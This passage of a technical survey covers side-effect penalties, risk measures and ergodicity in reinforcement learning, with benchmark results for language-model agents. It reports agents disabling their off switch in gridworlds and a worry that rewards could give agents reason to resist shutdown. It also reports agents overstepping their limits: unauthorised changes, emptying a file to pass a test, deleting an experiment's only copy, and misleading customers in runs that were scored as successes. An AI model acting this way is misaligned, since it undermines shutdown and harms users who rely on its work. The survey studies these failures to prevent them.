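| **Penalty d** | 0 | 0.475 | 0.7 |

Breaking A puts two states out of reach, "both intact" and "only B broken", so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475. The other two states become easier to reach, but these gains do not reduce the penalty. Without discounting, the penalties are 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two.

Earlier methods penalized the agent only if it could no longer return to the baseline state. This penalty reaches its maximum as soon as one vase breaks, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking a second. Relative reachability still penalizes breaking the second vase, though less than the first. If many vases can break independently, each breakage halves the number of reachable states, and the undiscounted penalty for breaking k of them is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is therefore only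 about twice the penalty for breaking one. In *Learning the Arrow of Time*, Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019) train a network to give higher scores to states that tend to come later when an agent acts at random. They report that breaking a hundred vases raises this score about a hundred times as much as breaking one.

A simpler measure, the number of states still reachable, can miss a loss. Suppose a cat would have knocked over vase B, and the robot saves B but breaks vase A. One vase survives either way, so the number of reachable states is the same. The undiscounted penalty is still 1/4, because the robot can no longer reach the state in which only B is broken.

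The weight β determines which permanent changes are worth making. If breaking a vase incurs a single penalty of 0.5β and saves two steps worth 1 each, the robot detours around the vase when β is above 4. If breaking an egg causes the same loss of reachability but lets the robot earn 50 for an omelette, it breaks the egg when β is below 100. With any weight between 4 and 100, the robot therefore avoids the vase and makes the omelette, while a ban on irreversible actions would forbid breaking either the vase or the egg.

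### Three baselines and the behaviour they encourage

Measuring side effects against the starting state, the obvious baseline, penalizes the agent for every change since then, whatever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a diner, who eats it. The agent cannot restore the starting state once the diner has eaten, so it can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the diner. They call this *interference*.

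The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner would have eaten anyway, so the agent has no reason to intervene. But this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own useful work, which is called *offsetting*. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline. After the rescue, the broken state is a few steps away, so its discounted reachability is slightly below 1, and the agent receives a small penalty at every step. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that this baseline encourages an agent to reverse its actions as far as possible, whatever harm that may do.

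*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is then penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. The method misses delayed effects unless it simulates what would happen next. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting after its action and the other after a step of inaction.

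This removes useful offsetting along with the harmful kind. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. One step later, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to prevent that. The paper recommends going back to a baseline of inaction from the start.

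Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that impact regularizers need a new baseline. They want the agent to undo changes that were only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not the consequences of completing it, such as the rescued vase. One remedy is to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays done, but they object that this could give it a reason to resist being switched off. For tasks with a definite goal, they suggest using a causal graph to identify the changes that follow from the goal, and forbidding the agent to undo them.

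Doing nothing is not always safe either. If an agent is driving along a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since inaction would lead to the same damage. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds that the stepwise baseline may encourage inaction when safety requires the agent to act.

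### Attainable utility preservation and the off switch

Turner and colleagues' *attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The agent's reward becomes

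R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ is the weight on the penalty. If the values of three auxiliary goals are 10, 6 and 4 after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 5 after some action, the changes add up to 4 and the action's penalty is λ × 4/20 = 0.2λ.

The reasoning is that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. An agent that protects its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. Relative reachability is roughly the special case in which each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state and only losses of ability count.

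AUP penalizes gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses, which matters if somebody is about to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch can still pursue every goal, whereas one that does nothing will be unable to pursue any. A penalty on losses alone does not discourage disabling the switch, because the agent loses no ability compared with doing nothing. AUP penalizes the absolute change, so this gain incurs a large penalty.

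This works only if the agent looks far enough ahead when it computes the penalty. In Turner and colleagues' example, the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, the difference in auxiliary reward is only 1, because it could still disable the switch on the next step. If it simulates doing nothing until the shutdown, the difference is close to 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

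The advantage comes from counting gains, not from the auxiliary goals. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent using relative reachability also left the switch alone when they changed the measure to count gains as well as losses. They warn that this version can also discourage desirable changes, since it penalizes an agent for giving itself or others new options.

### Results in small gridworlds

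Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and penalty in four simulated grids. The table shows whether an agent learned the unwanted behaviour when the penalty was discounted relative reachability, counting only losses.

| Environment | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the diner's dish off the belt | Yes | No | No |
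| Vase | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt | No | Yes | No |
| Box | Pushes a box into a corner for good | No | No | No |
| Off switch | Disables the switch | No | Yes | Not tested |

In the box test, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal, and it cannot restore the starting state no matter which way it pushes the box. A penalty based only on returning to the baseline therefore failed with all three baselines. Relative reachability led the agent to take a slightly longer path and push the box somewhere it could still be moved.

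These results show what each design can achieve with a well-chosen weight. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues picked the weight β that scored best on a hidden measure, which included the side effect. A designer who has not thought of the side effect cannot tune the weight this way.

Turner and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals for AUP in five similar tests. The agent had to avoid trapping a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

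| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction) | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

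Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and absolute changes. The two papers disagree about whether an agent with a starting-state baseline leaves the off switch alone, possibly because of the weights. In Turner and colleagues' test, it did so only when λ was above 1. Five random goals were enough for a version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment to avoid side effects.

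In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from the idea that an agent may later have to do a different task in the same environment. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to complete randomly chosen future tasks, each with a particular state to reach. To prevent interference, they gave the agent full credit for a task whenever it could do the task at least as well as if it had done nothing. They proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, where the measure creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

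In the two puzzles, an agent collecting coins could permanently trap two or three boxes. The weight used was the highest at which the agent could still do its task, and choosing it this way requires no knowledge of the side effects. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for Sushi and the average number of side effects per episode in the other columns.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
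|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, with a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded only for being able to return had no more reward to lose after the first coin, and it trapped every box. The exact calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network could handle that puzzle, but the agent still trapped about one box per episode.

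### AUP in SafeLife

Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a world of 1,000 states. AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, but its effects on green cells did not change its reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

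AUP used a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network that compressed each image of the game into one number. The table compares AUP with PPO, which had no penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, many green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

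An agent with a simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP in the removal task and the task with many green patterns, but earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing. These figures come from the levels the agents had trained on. When Turner and colleagues trained agents on more levels, side effects tended to increase, though AUP still caused fewer than PPO.

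### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent papers still use these penalties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that are unsure what state they are in, by comparing the expected values of auxiliary goals before and after an action. The penalty ranks fourth among the paper's five objectives, below deferring to people, preserving the off switch and telling the truth, and above the task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only changes for the worse.

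*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes, however, that for agents built on language models, researchers have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation, not training. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the benchmark specifies which changes the user has authorised, and every other change counts as a side effect. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer might also comment on a linked internal ticket.

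The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the benchmark automatically counts the goal as met and treats any change made before asking the user as unauthorised. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs had side effects. Success rates were a poor indicator of how careful a model was. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

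This benchmark measures whether the agent had permission, not whether it caused damage or whether anyone could repair it. Other benchmarks measure damage directly. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents tasks with a separate executable test for harm and counts the runs that both succeed and cause harm. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) checked for side effects in long computer tasks and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often caused harmful ones, in one case using up all of a computer's storage to continue the task.

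Such tests again depend on someone's list of what is allowed or what is harmful. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that people often cannot foresee side effects before an agent attempts a task, and recommends a separate review of the whole run to find them. Relative reachability was meant to avoid such lists, but nobody can enumerate the states of an office's computers. Waghmare and Sufi cite relative reachability as a precedent for their reversibility classes, which people assign to each tool.

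### Descriptions, weights and permanent change

Even when a designer can list all the states, the penalty depends on how the designer describes them. If a vase is either intact or broken, breaking it puts one of two states out of reach, so the undiscounted penalty is 1/2. If the description also records which of ten places the intact vase is in, the penalty is 10/11. If it also distinguishes ninety arrangements of the broken pieces, all of which the robot can produce, the penalty falls to 10/100. If the description omits the vase, the penalty is zero.

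Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper offers a partial remedy by giving credit for reaching a similar state. If the closest the agent can get to a state is a distance of 0.1, that state's reachability is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, instead of 0. Small differences in the description then matter less, but someone has to choose a distance measure that puts a broken vase far from an intact one. AUP does not remove the dependence on the description either. In SafeLife, auxiliary goals based on random combinations of pixels only slightly reduced side effects in three of the four tasks.

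A very detailed description causes a further problem in chaotic environments, where almost any action changes almost everything. Lindner and colleagues explain that an agent that accounts for its effect on the weather may find the penalty for every action too high. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, rather than comparing two particular futures, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

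A side-effect penalty may fail to protect other people's abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's own ability to pursue goals. If a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could before, but the people who use the cupboard can no longer open it. The penalty could include other people's abilities, but this requires a model of what they can do and want.

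Another objection is that the basic penalty counts all lost states equally. If one vase in the two-vase world is an heirloom and the other is cheap, breaking either puts half the states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 in both cases. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where the agent's penalty depends on the mass of waste. The agent might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen, and no overall weight on the penalty would correct this.

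In reply, Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. If states with the heirloom intact count three times as much as the others, the penalty is 6/8 for breaking the heirloom and 4/8 for breaking the cheap vase. In AUP, the designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value. Both replies require the designer to do some of the work that the penalty was supposed to save, and a designer who has forgotten the heirloom will not give it a higher weight. Even so, an unweighted penalty gives some protection to things that nobody remembered, while a list of error states gives them none.

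Finally, many tasks require permanent change. In the omelette example, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, and in the coin puzzles, an agent can make necessary irreversible changes while avoiding unnecessary ones. But this depends on the penalty's weight, λ. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. Its reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and it never finished when λ was above 1. In SafeLife, agents with a high enough weight stopped moving.

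Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the range of good weights may be very narrow. A designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that causes harm.

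## Policies the two definitions rank in opposite order

Outcome-based measures can rate a careless policy as safer than a careful one, as with the robot whose shortest route breaks a vase. Four invented policies show how far the two definitions can disagree:

- Policy A always returns 10 and harms nothing.
- Policy B always returns 12 and always breaks something irreplaceable that the reward ignores.
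- Policy C returns 20 or 0 with equal probability and harms nothing.
- Policy D returns 11 in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, it enters a fatal state and returns −100.

Suppose the designer has listed both B's breakage and D's fatal state as bad states.

### Four policies under five measures

These are returns rather than costs, so the worst cases are the lowest numbers, and a higher VaR or CVaR means less risk.

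| Policy | Mean | Variance | VaR, 5% | CVaR, worst 5% | Chance of entering a bad state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| C | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 9.89 | 122 | 11 | −11.2 | 1% |

The returns of A and B never vary, so their mean, VaR and CVaR are all the same number. Every run of C returns 10 more or 10 less than C's mean, so the variance is 10² = 100. Half of C's runs return 0, so the worst 5% all return 0.

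D's mean is 0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × (−100) = 9.89, and its variance is 0.99 × 1.11² + 0.01 × 109.89², or about 122. Its VaR is 11 because only 1% of runs return less than that. The worst 5% of runs consist of the fatal 1% and another 4% that return 11, so CVaR is (0.01 × (−100) + 0.04 × 11)/0.05 = −11.2.

| Measure | Order from least to most risky |
|---|---|
| Variance | A and B equal, then C, D |
| VaR, 5% | B, D, A, C |
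| CVaR, worst 5% | B, A, C, D |
| Chance of entering a bad state | A and C equal, then D, B |

CVaR ranks B first, and the state-based measure ranks it last. Changing the share of worst runs that CVaR averages would not remove this disagreement, because B has the highest CVaR at every share. The order of C and D does depend on the share. If it is above about 10%, the average includes enough of D's ordinary runs, alongside the fatal ones, that CVaR ranks D as safer than C.

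Suppose a fifth policy always returns 12 and breaks nothing. Its returns have the same distribution as B's, so any law-invariant measure of the return (one that counts equal distributions as equally risky) must give both policies the same rating. Replacing CVaR with another such measure therefore cannot reveal B's damage. Monotonicity also puts B ahead of A, because B earns more in every run.

The state-based measure, in turn, does not depend on the return. If C returned 20,000 or −19,980 instead of 20 or 0, its mean return would still be 10 and its chance of entering a bad state would still be 0%.

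### Coding agents that succeed and do harm

Real software agents can behave roughly like policy B. In one task from *VeriHarm-Bench*, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and does not append the same content again when rerun. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change, and passed the task's test.

The benchmark contains 150 such tasks. If a completed task counts as 1 and a failed one as 0, an agent's completion rate determines the CVaR of its results. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 1.3% of tasks, so the worst 5% of its results are about one-quarter failures and average 0.7.

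| Agent | Tasks completed | CVaR, worst 5% | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 0.7 | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.5 | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.3% | 0.1 | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.5-Pro | 89.3% | 0 | 53.7% | 35.6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 has the best CVaR and the highest rate of harm. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 in completed tasks is within the margin of error, but its rate of harm is 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6-Sol's, a gap much too large to be due to chance.

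The rates do not measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use. The researchers built the benchmark by having a language model reword ordinary tasks until a weaker agent both succeeded and did harm, and then kept the best 150 of 1,046 such cases.

Success was also a poor guide to safety in the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, though the pattern was less consistent. Qwen 3.5 Plus met the goal more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5% of runs against 85.6%) but made unauthorised changes nearly five times as often (25.9% against 5.5%). However, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest success rate, 95.5%, and a below-average rate of unauthorised changes, 12.4%.

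### A risk-averse learner and an overfull tank

The same thing can happen when an agent is explicitly trained to avoid risk. Geibel and Wysotzki tested this in 2005 on their tank-control task, using an algorithm that Neuneier and Mihatsch published in 1999. The algorithm has a setting, κ, that runs from −1 to 1. Low values make the agent seek policies with good best cases, and high values make it avoid policies with bad worst cases.

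At every setting of κ, the agent learned to keep the outflow at the specified rate of 0.8. This policy earns the best possible return on every run, so its best and worst cases are the same and there is no trade-off for κ to control.

A calculation from the paper's parameters shows how dangerous this policy is in the simpler version of the task, which limits only the tank's level. The level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. At each step it changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The inflows average 1.8, 1.8, 1.5 and 1.5 over the first four steps, so with a constant outflow of 0.8 the mean level after four steps is

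0.4 + 0.1 × (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 0.74

This is only 0.01 below the ceiling. Each inflow has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.05. Inflows at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95, which falls by 0.05 for each further step between them. The correlations among the first four inflows, including each inflow's correlation of 1 with itself, add up to 15. The standard deviation of the level is therefore

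0.1 × 0.05 × √15 ≈ 0.019

The ceiling is about half a standard deviation above the mean. The inflows are normally distributed, so the tank is overfull at the fourth step in about 30% of runs.

Later, the average inflow falls below 0.8 and the tank drains. By step 14 the mean level is 0.32 with a standard deviation of about 0.061, so about 13% of runs are below the floor. Because the inflows are strongly correlated, a run that overfills early almost never falls below the floor later. The policy therefore breaks one limit or the other in more than 40% of runs.

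Avoiding this requires only small deviations from the specified outflow of 0.8. With the chance of breaking the level limits capped at 10%, Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm learned policies whose squared deviations added up to about 0.02 over the 16 steps, which is equivalent to missing the specified outflow by 0.035 at every step.

Geibel and Wysotzki point out a similar problem in their grid world, where a policy that heads for the error cells as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for a goal as fast as possible. Runs that end in an error cell always return 0, so an agent that reliably reaches one has a very predictable return. Worst-case methods do not help either, because every policy in the grid has the same worst case.

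### Predictable and unpredictable rewards

In these examples, the reward omits the harm. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020) shows that variance can also be misleading when the reward includes everything that matters. In its example, the agent is equally likely to be in either of two states at each step, and it knows which one before it acts.

| Policy | Reward in state 1 | Reward in state 2 | Mean per step | Variance per step |
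|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Noisy | 4 + noise | 8 + noise | 6 | 4 + σ² |

The noise has mean zero and variance σ², so the noisy policy has the lower variance whenever σ² is below 12. But the predictable policy never earns less than 2 in a step, while the noisy policy's losses have no limit if the noise is normally distributed. If σ is 3, the noisy policy loses money in about 5% of steps.

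Vadori and colleagues split the return into the reward the agent could expect, given its state and action, and the surprise, which is the actual reward minus that expectation. The running total of the surprises is a *martingale*, a process whose expected next change is always zero. Vadori and colleagues propose penalising only the variance of the surprises, which is 0 per step for the predictable policy and σ² for the noisy one.

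They compared this penalty with a penalty on ordinary variance in a simulated investment task. The agent could put money in a stock or in a risk-free asset. The risk-free rate changed with the state of the market, but the agent knew it in advance. As the penalty on surprises rose, the agent moved out of the stock and into the risk-free asset. As the penalty on ordinary variance rose, it stopped investing in either, because changes in the risk-free rate also added to the variance.

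This penalty is not law-invariant with respect to the return. A reward that is equally likely to be 2 or 10 counts as riskless if it is known from the state in advance, but as risky if a coin toss decides it after the agent has acted. Although the penalty uses this information about states, it is still not sensitive to harm. Policy B's penalty would be zero because its return is fully predictable.

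The case against variance is also weaker for long runs. With normal noise and σ = 3, CVaR over the worst 5% of single steps is 2 for the predictable policy and about −1.3 for the noisy one, so the predictable policy ranks higher. Over 100 steps, the totals are close to normally distributed, and CVaR is about 517 for the predictable policy and 526 for the noisy one. An owner who cares only about the total has good reason to choose the noisy policy.

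### Large losses without a bad state

State-based risk has the opposite weakness. Suppose a trading program starts the year with $100,000, and the only listed error state is an empty account. One strategy always gains $5,000. Another gains $60,000 or loses $48,000 with equal probability, for an average gain of $6,000.

Neither strategy can empty the account within the year, so both have a state-based risk of zero. A designer who maximises the expected return within a limit on that risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki do, would choose the second strategy. CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is a gain of $5,000 for the first strategy and a loss of $48,000 for the second.

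The loss is recoverable, since the program can go on trading, but it would have to gain 92% on the remaining $52,000 to get back to its starting balance. The designer could list every balance below $60,000 as an error state, but a $2 loss from $60,001 would then count as entering an error state, and a balance of $10,000 would count as no worse than one of $59,999.

A company that runs thousands of these programs can reasonably ignore such losses for the most part if the programs' results are independent, because its total will be close to the expected total, but someone whose savings are in a single account cannot.

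### Slight and severe violations

In the four-policy table, the state-based measure rates D as far safer than B because D has a 1% chance of entering a bad state and B has a 100% chance. If D's fatal state is a person's death and B's irreplaceable object is a family vase, most people would reverse that order. CVaR ranks D last, but only because the designer happened to give the fatal state a return of −100.

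*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to take severity into account. One of its test systems is a thermostat that should keep a temperature between 20 and 21 °C. Suppose one controller lets the temperature reach 21.1 °C in 10% of runs, and another lets it reach 35 °C in 5% of runs.

| Controller | Chance of leaving the range | Average excess over all runs | Average excess in the worst 5% |
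|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches 21.1 °C in 10% of runs | 10% | 0.01 °C | 0.1 °C |
| Reaches 35 °C in 5% of runs | 5% | 0.7 °C | 14 °C |

The second controller has half the chance of an error but lets the temperature rise far higher by either measure. Chapman and colleagues therefore judge a controller by how far the temperature strays from the range at its worst moment, averaged over the worst cases. An earlier paper, *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019), says that distance from the boundary may matter when nobody knows exactly where the boundary is, or when small violations are inevitable and only extreme ones must be avoided.

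A list of bad states can also include trivial breaches. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, and found at least one breach of the rules in 48 of them (83%). Across all the runs studied, including those with lower scores, very common breaches included messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and doing simple arithmetic without the required calculator. If any breach counts as a bad state, those 48 perfect runs were unsafe, and an agent that skipped the calculator is as unsafe as one that refunded the wrong customer.

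*Task Success Is Not Enough* goes a little further by recording whether anyone outside the workspace could see an unauthorised change, as they could in about half of the runs with such changes. But it would still count emailing the wrong client about lunch the same as emailing them a competitor's prices.

### Harms missing from the list or from the state

If the designer had not thought to list B's irreplaceable object, B's chance of entering a bad state would drop from 100% to 0%. B would then be safest or joint safest on every measure in the table and would also have the highest mean.

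*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind. When the disk filled up during a software build, an agent made room by deleting the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so the deletion destroyed weeks of computation. The run counted as solved. Deleting a directory is routine, so a useful list of risky states would have had to include the loss of a file's only copy, and the system would have had to know which files had copies elsewhere.

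*VeriHarm-Bench* checks for only one harm per task, so an agent that avoids that harm but damages something else counts as safe. It also inspects only the final state of the files. If an agent gives everyone access to a private folder and restores the restriction before finishing, the test detects no harm, although somebody could have copied the contents in the meantime.

Other harms do not change anything the state describes. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. An agent could leave the database correct but misinform the customer about a price or a rule. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes contained a violation, such as a false statement, a breach of company policy or a disregarded request. Counting only runs without violations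 changed the ranking of the models.

Those percentages are approximate because GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The range is wide partly because it covers many kinds of violation. But the misinformed-customer example does not depend on the exact rate. If the state consists only of database records, an honest agent and one that misled the customer are in the same state, however carefully the designer writes the list.

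### Failures caught and missed

A penalty on lost reachability, such as relative reachability, can cover some permanent harms that are missing from the list of bad states. The table includes it alongside the two main definitions. Each entry uses the reward and the list of bad states from its row's example.

| Failure | Variance or CVaR of the return | Chance of entering a listed bad state | Penalty on lost reachability |
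|---|---|---|---|
| A rare run with a disastrous return (policy D) | Caught | Caught | Caught if the damage is permanent |
| Large swings in return without other harm (policy C, the trading program) | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Permanent damage that the reward ignores (policy B) | Missed | Caught | Caught if the state description includes the object |
| A broken limit with a perfect return (the tank) | Missed | Caught | Missed if the level can return to its range |
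| Noise that is smaller than the predictable swings (the two-state example) | Variance misses it; CVaR catches it over one step but not over 100 | Missed | Missed |
| A severe violation that is rarer than a slight one (the thermostat) | Missed if the reward ignores temperature | Missed | Missed if the temperature can return to its range |
| Permanent harm that nobody listed (the deleted experiment) | Missed | Missed | Caught if the state description includes the files |
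| Temporary harm that nobody listed (the opened folder) | Missed | Missed | Missed |

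## Repeated exposure and the length of the time horizon

A danger that is unlikely on one occasion can become almost certain over many, so whether a policy counts as risky under either definition can depend on the length of the period. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and leads through a crowd, where someone destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route goes around the crowd and takes 20 steps.

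### A delivery robot on one trip and on a hundred

A successful trip earns 90 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one. For a single trip, the direct route's expected return is 0.99 × 90, or about 89, so it looks better. But the robot earns nothing from its tenth trip unless it survives the first nine. Over n trips, the direct route's expected total is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

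| Trips | Direct route, expected total | Safe route, total | Chance of destruction on the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 | 1% |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 | 20% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 21% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 | Over 99.99% |

The safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip on. The expected total over the robot's whole life therefore accounts for the fatal state, even though the reward includes no penalty for it, because a destroyed robot loses all its future earnings. The average for a single trip leaves those earnings out.

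Other outcome-based measures switch to the safe route at different points. The chance of destruction stays below 5% for five trips, so the 5% VaR of the return favours the direct route up to the fifth trip and the safe route after that. CVaR over the worst 5% of cases favours the safe route from the start, by 80 to 72.

Whether a route meets a limit on state-based risk also depends on the period. If the owner accepts at most a 5% chance of destruction, the direct route is acceptable for five trips but not for six. The period can even change which route is riskier. Suppose a third route has a 10% chance of destroying the robot on the first trip and is harmless afterwards. It is riskier than the direct route over ten trips (10% against 9.6%) but less risky over eleven (10% against 10.5%).

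All this assumes that nobody replaces the robot. If the owner can buy a new one for the equivalent of c points, the direct route earns 89.1 − 0.01c per trip on average, which is more than 80 whenever c is below 910. The single-trip average, including replacement costs, is the right figure for the owner of a large fleet of cheap robots.

### Ergodic reward processes

Baumann and colleagues explain the problem by comparing the average reward of many robots on the same trip with the average reward of one robot over an endless series of trips. They call a reward process *ergodic* if the two averages are equal at every step with probability 1. The averages differ on the direct route, where the average across robots is 89 on the first trip but each robot's long-run average is 0.

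A weaker property, *asymptotic* ergodicity, requires the two averages to agree only in the long run. The direct route has this property. If destroyed robots count as earning 0, the average across robots falls to 33 on the hundredth trip and 0.004 on the thousandth.

In a related sense, "ergodic" means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Baumann and colleagues prove that a finite Markov chain (the sequence of states under a fixed policy) produces ergodic rewards if it is ergodic in this sense, has no fixed cycle, and has a starting state drawn from its long-run distribution. For asymptotic ergodicity, it is enough that the chain has no fixed cycle and always ends up in the same group of states. On the direct route, that group is the single state "destroyed".

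They also list absorbing states as breaking ergodicity, but by their own theorem, a single absorbing state breaks only the strict version. Both versions can fail if the agent may end up in separate groups of states. For example, if a robot starts in either a small town or a big city and can never move between them, its long-run average depends on where it started.

### A coin toss that grows on average and ruins most players

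Even asymptotic ergodicity can fail when rewards multiply. Suppose a player stakes all their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases it by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) points out that, as time passes, the probability that an individual player's growth rate is close to this rate of loss approaches one.

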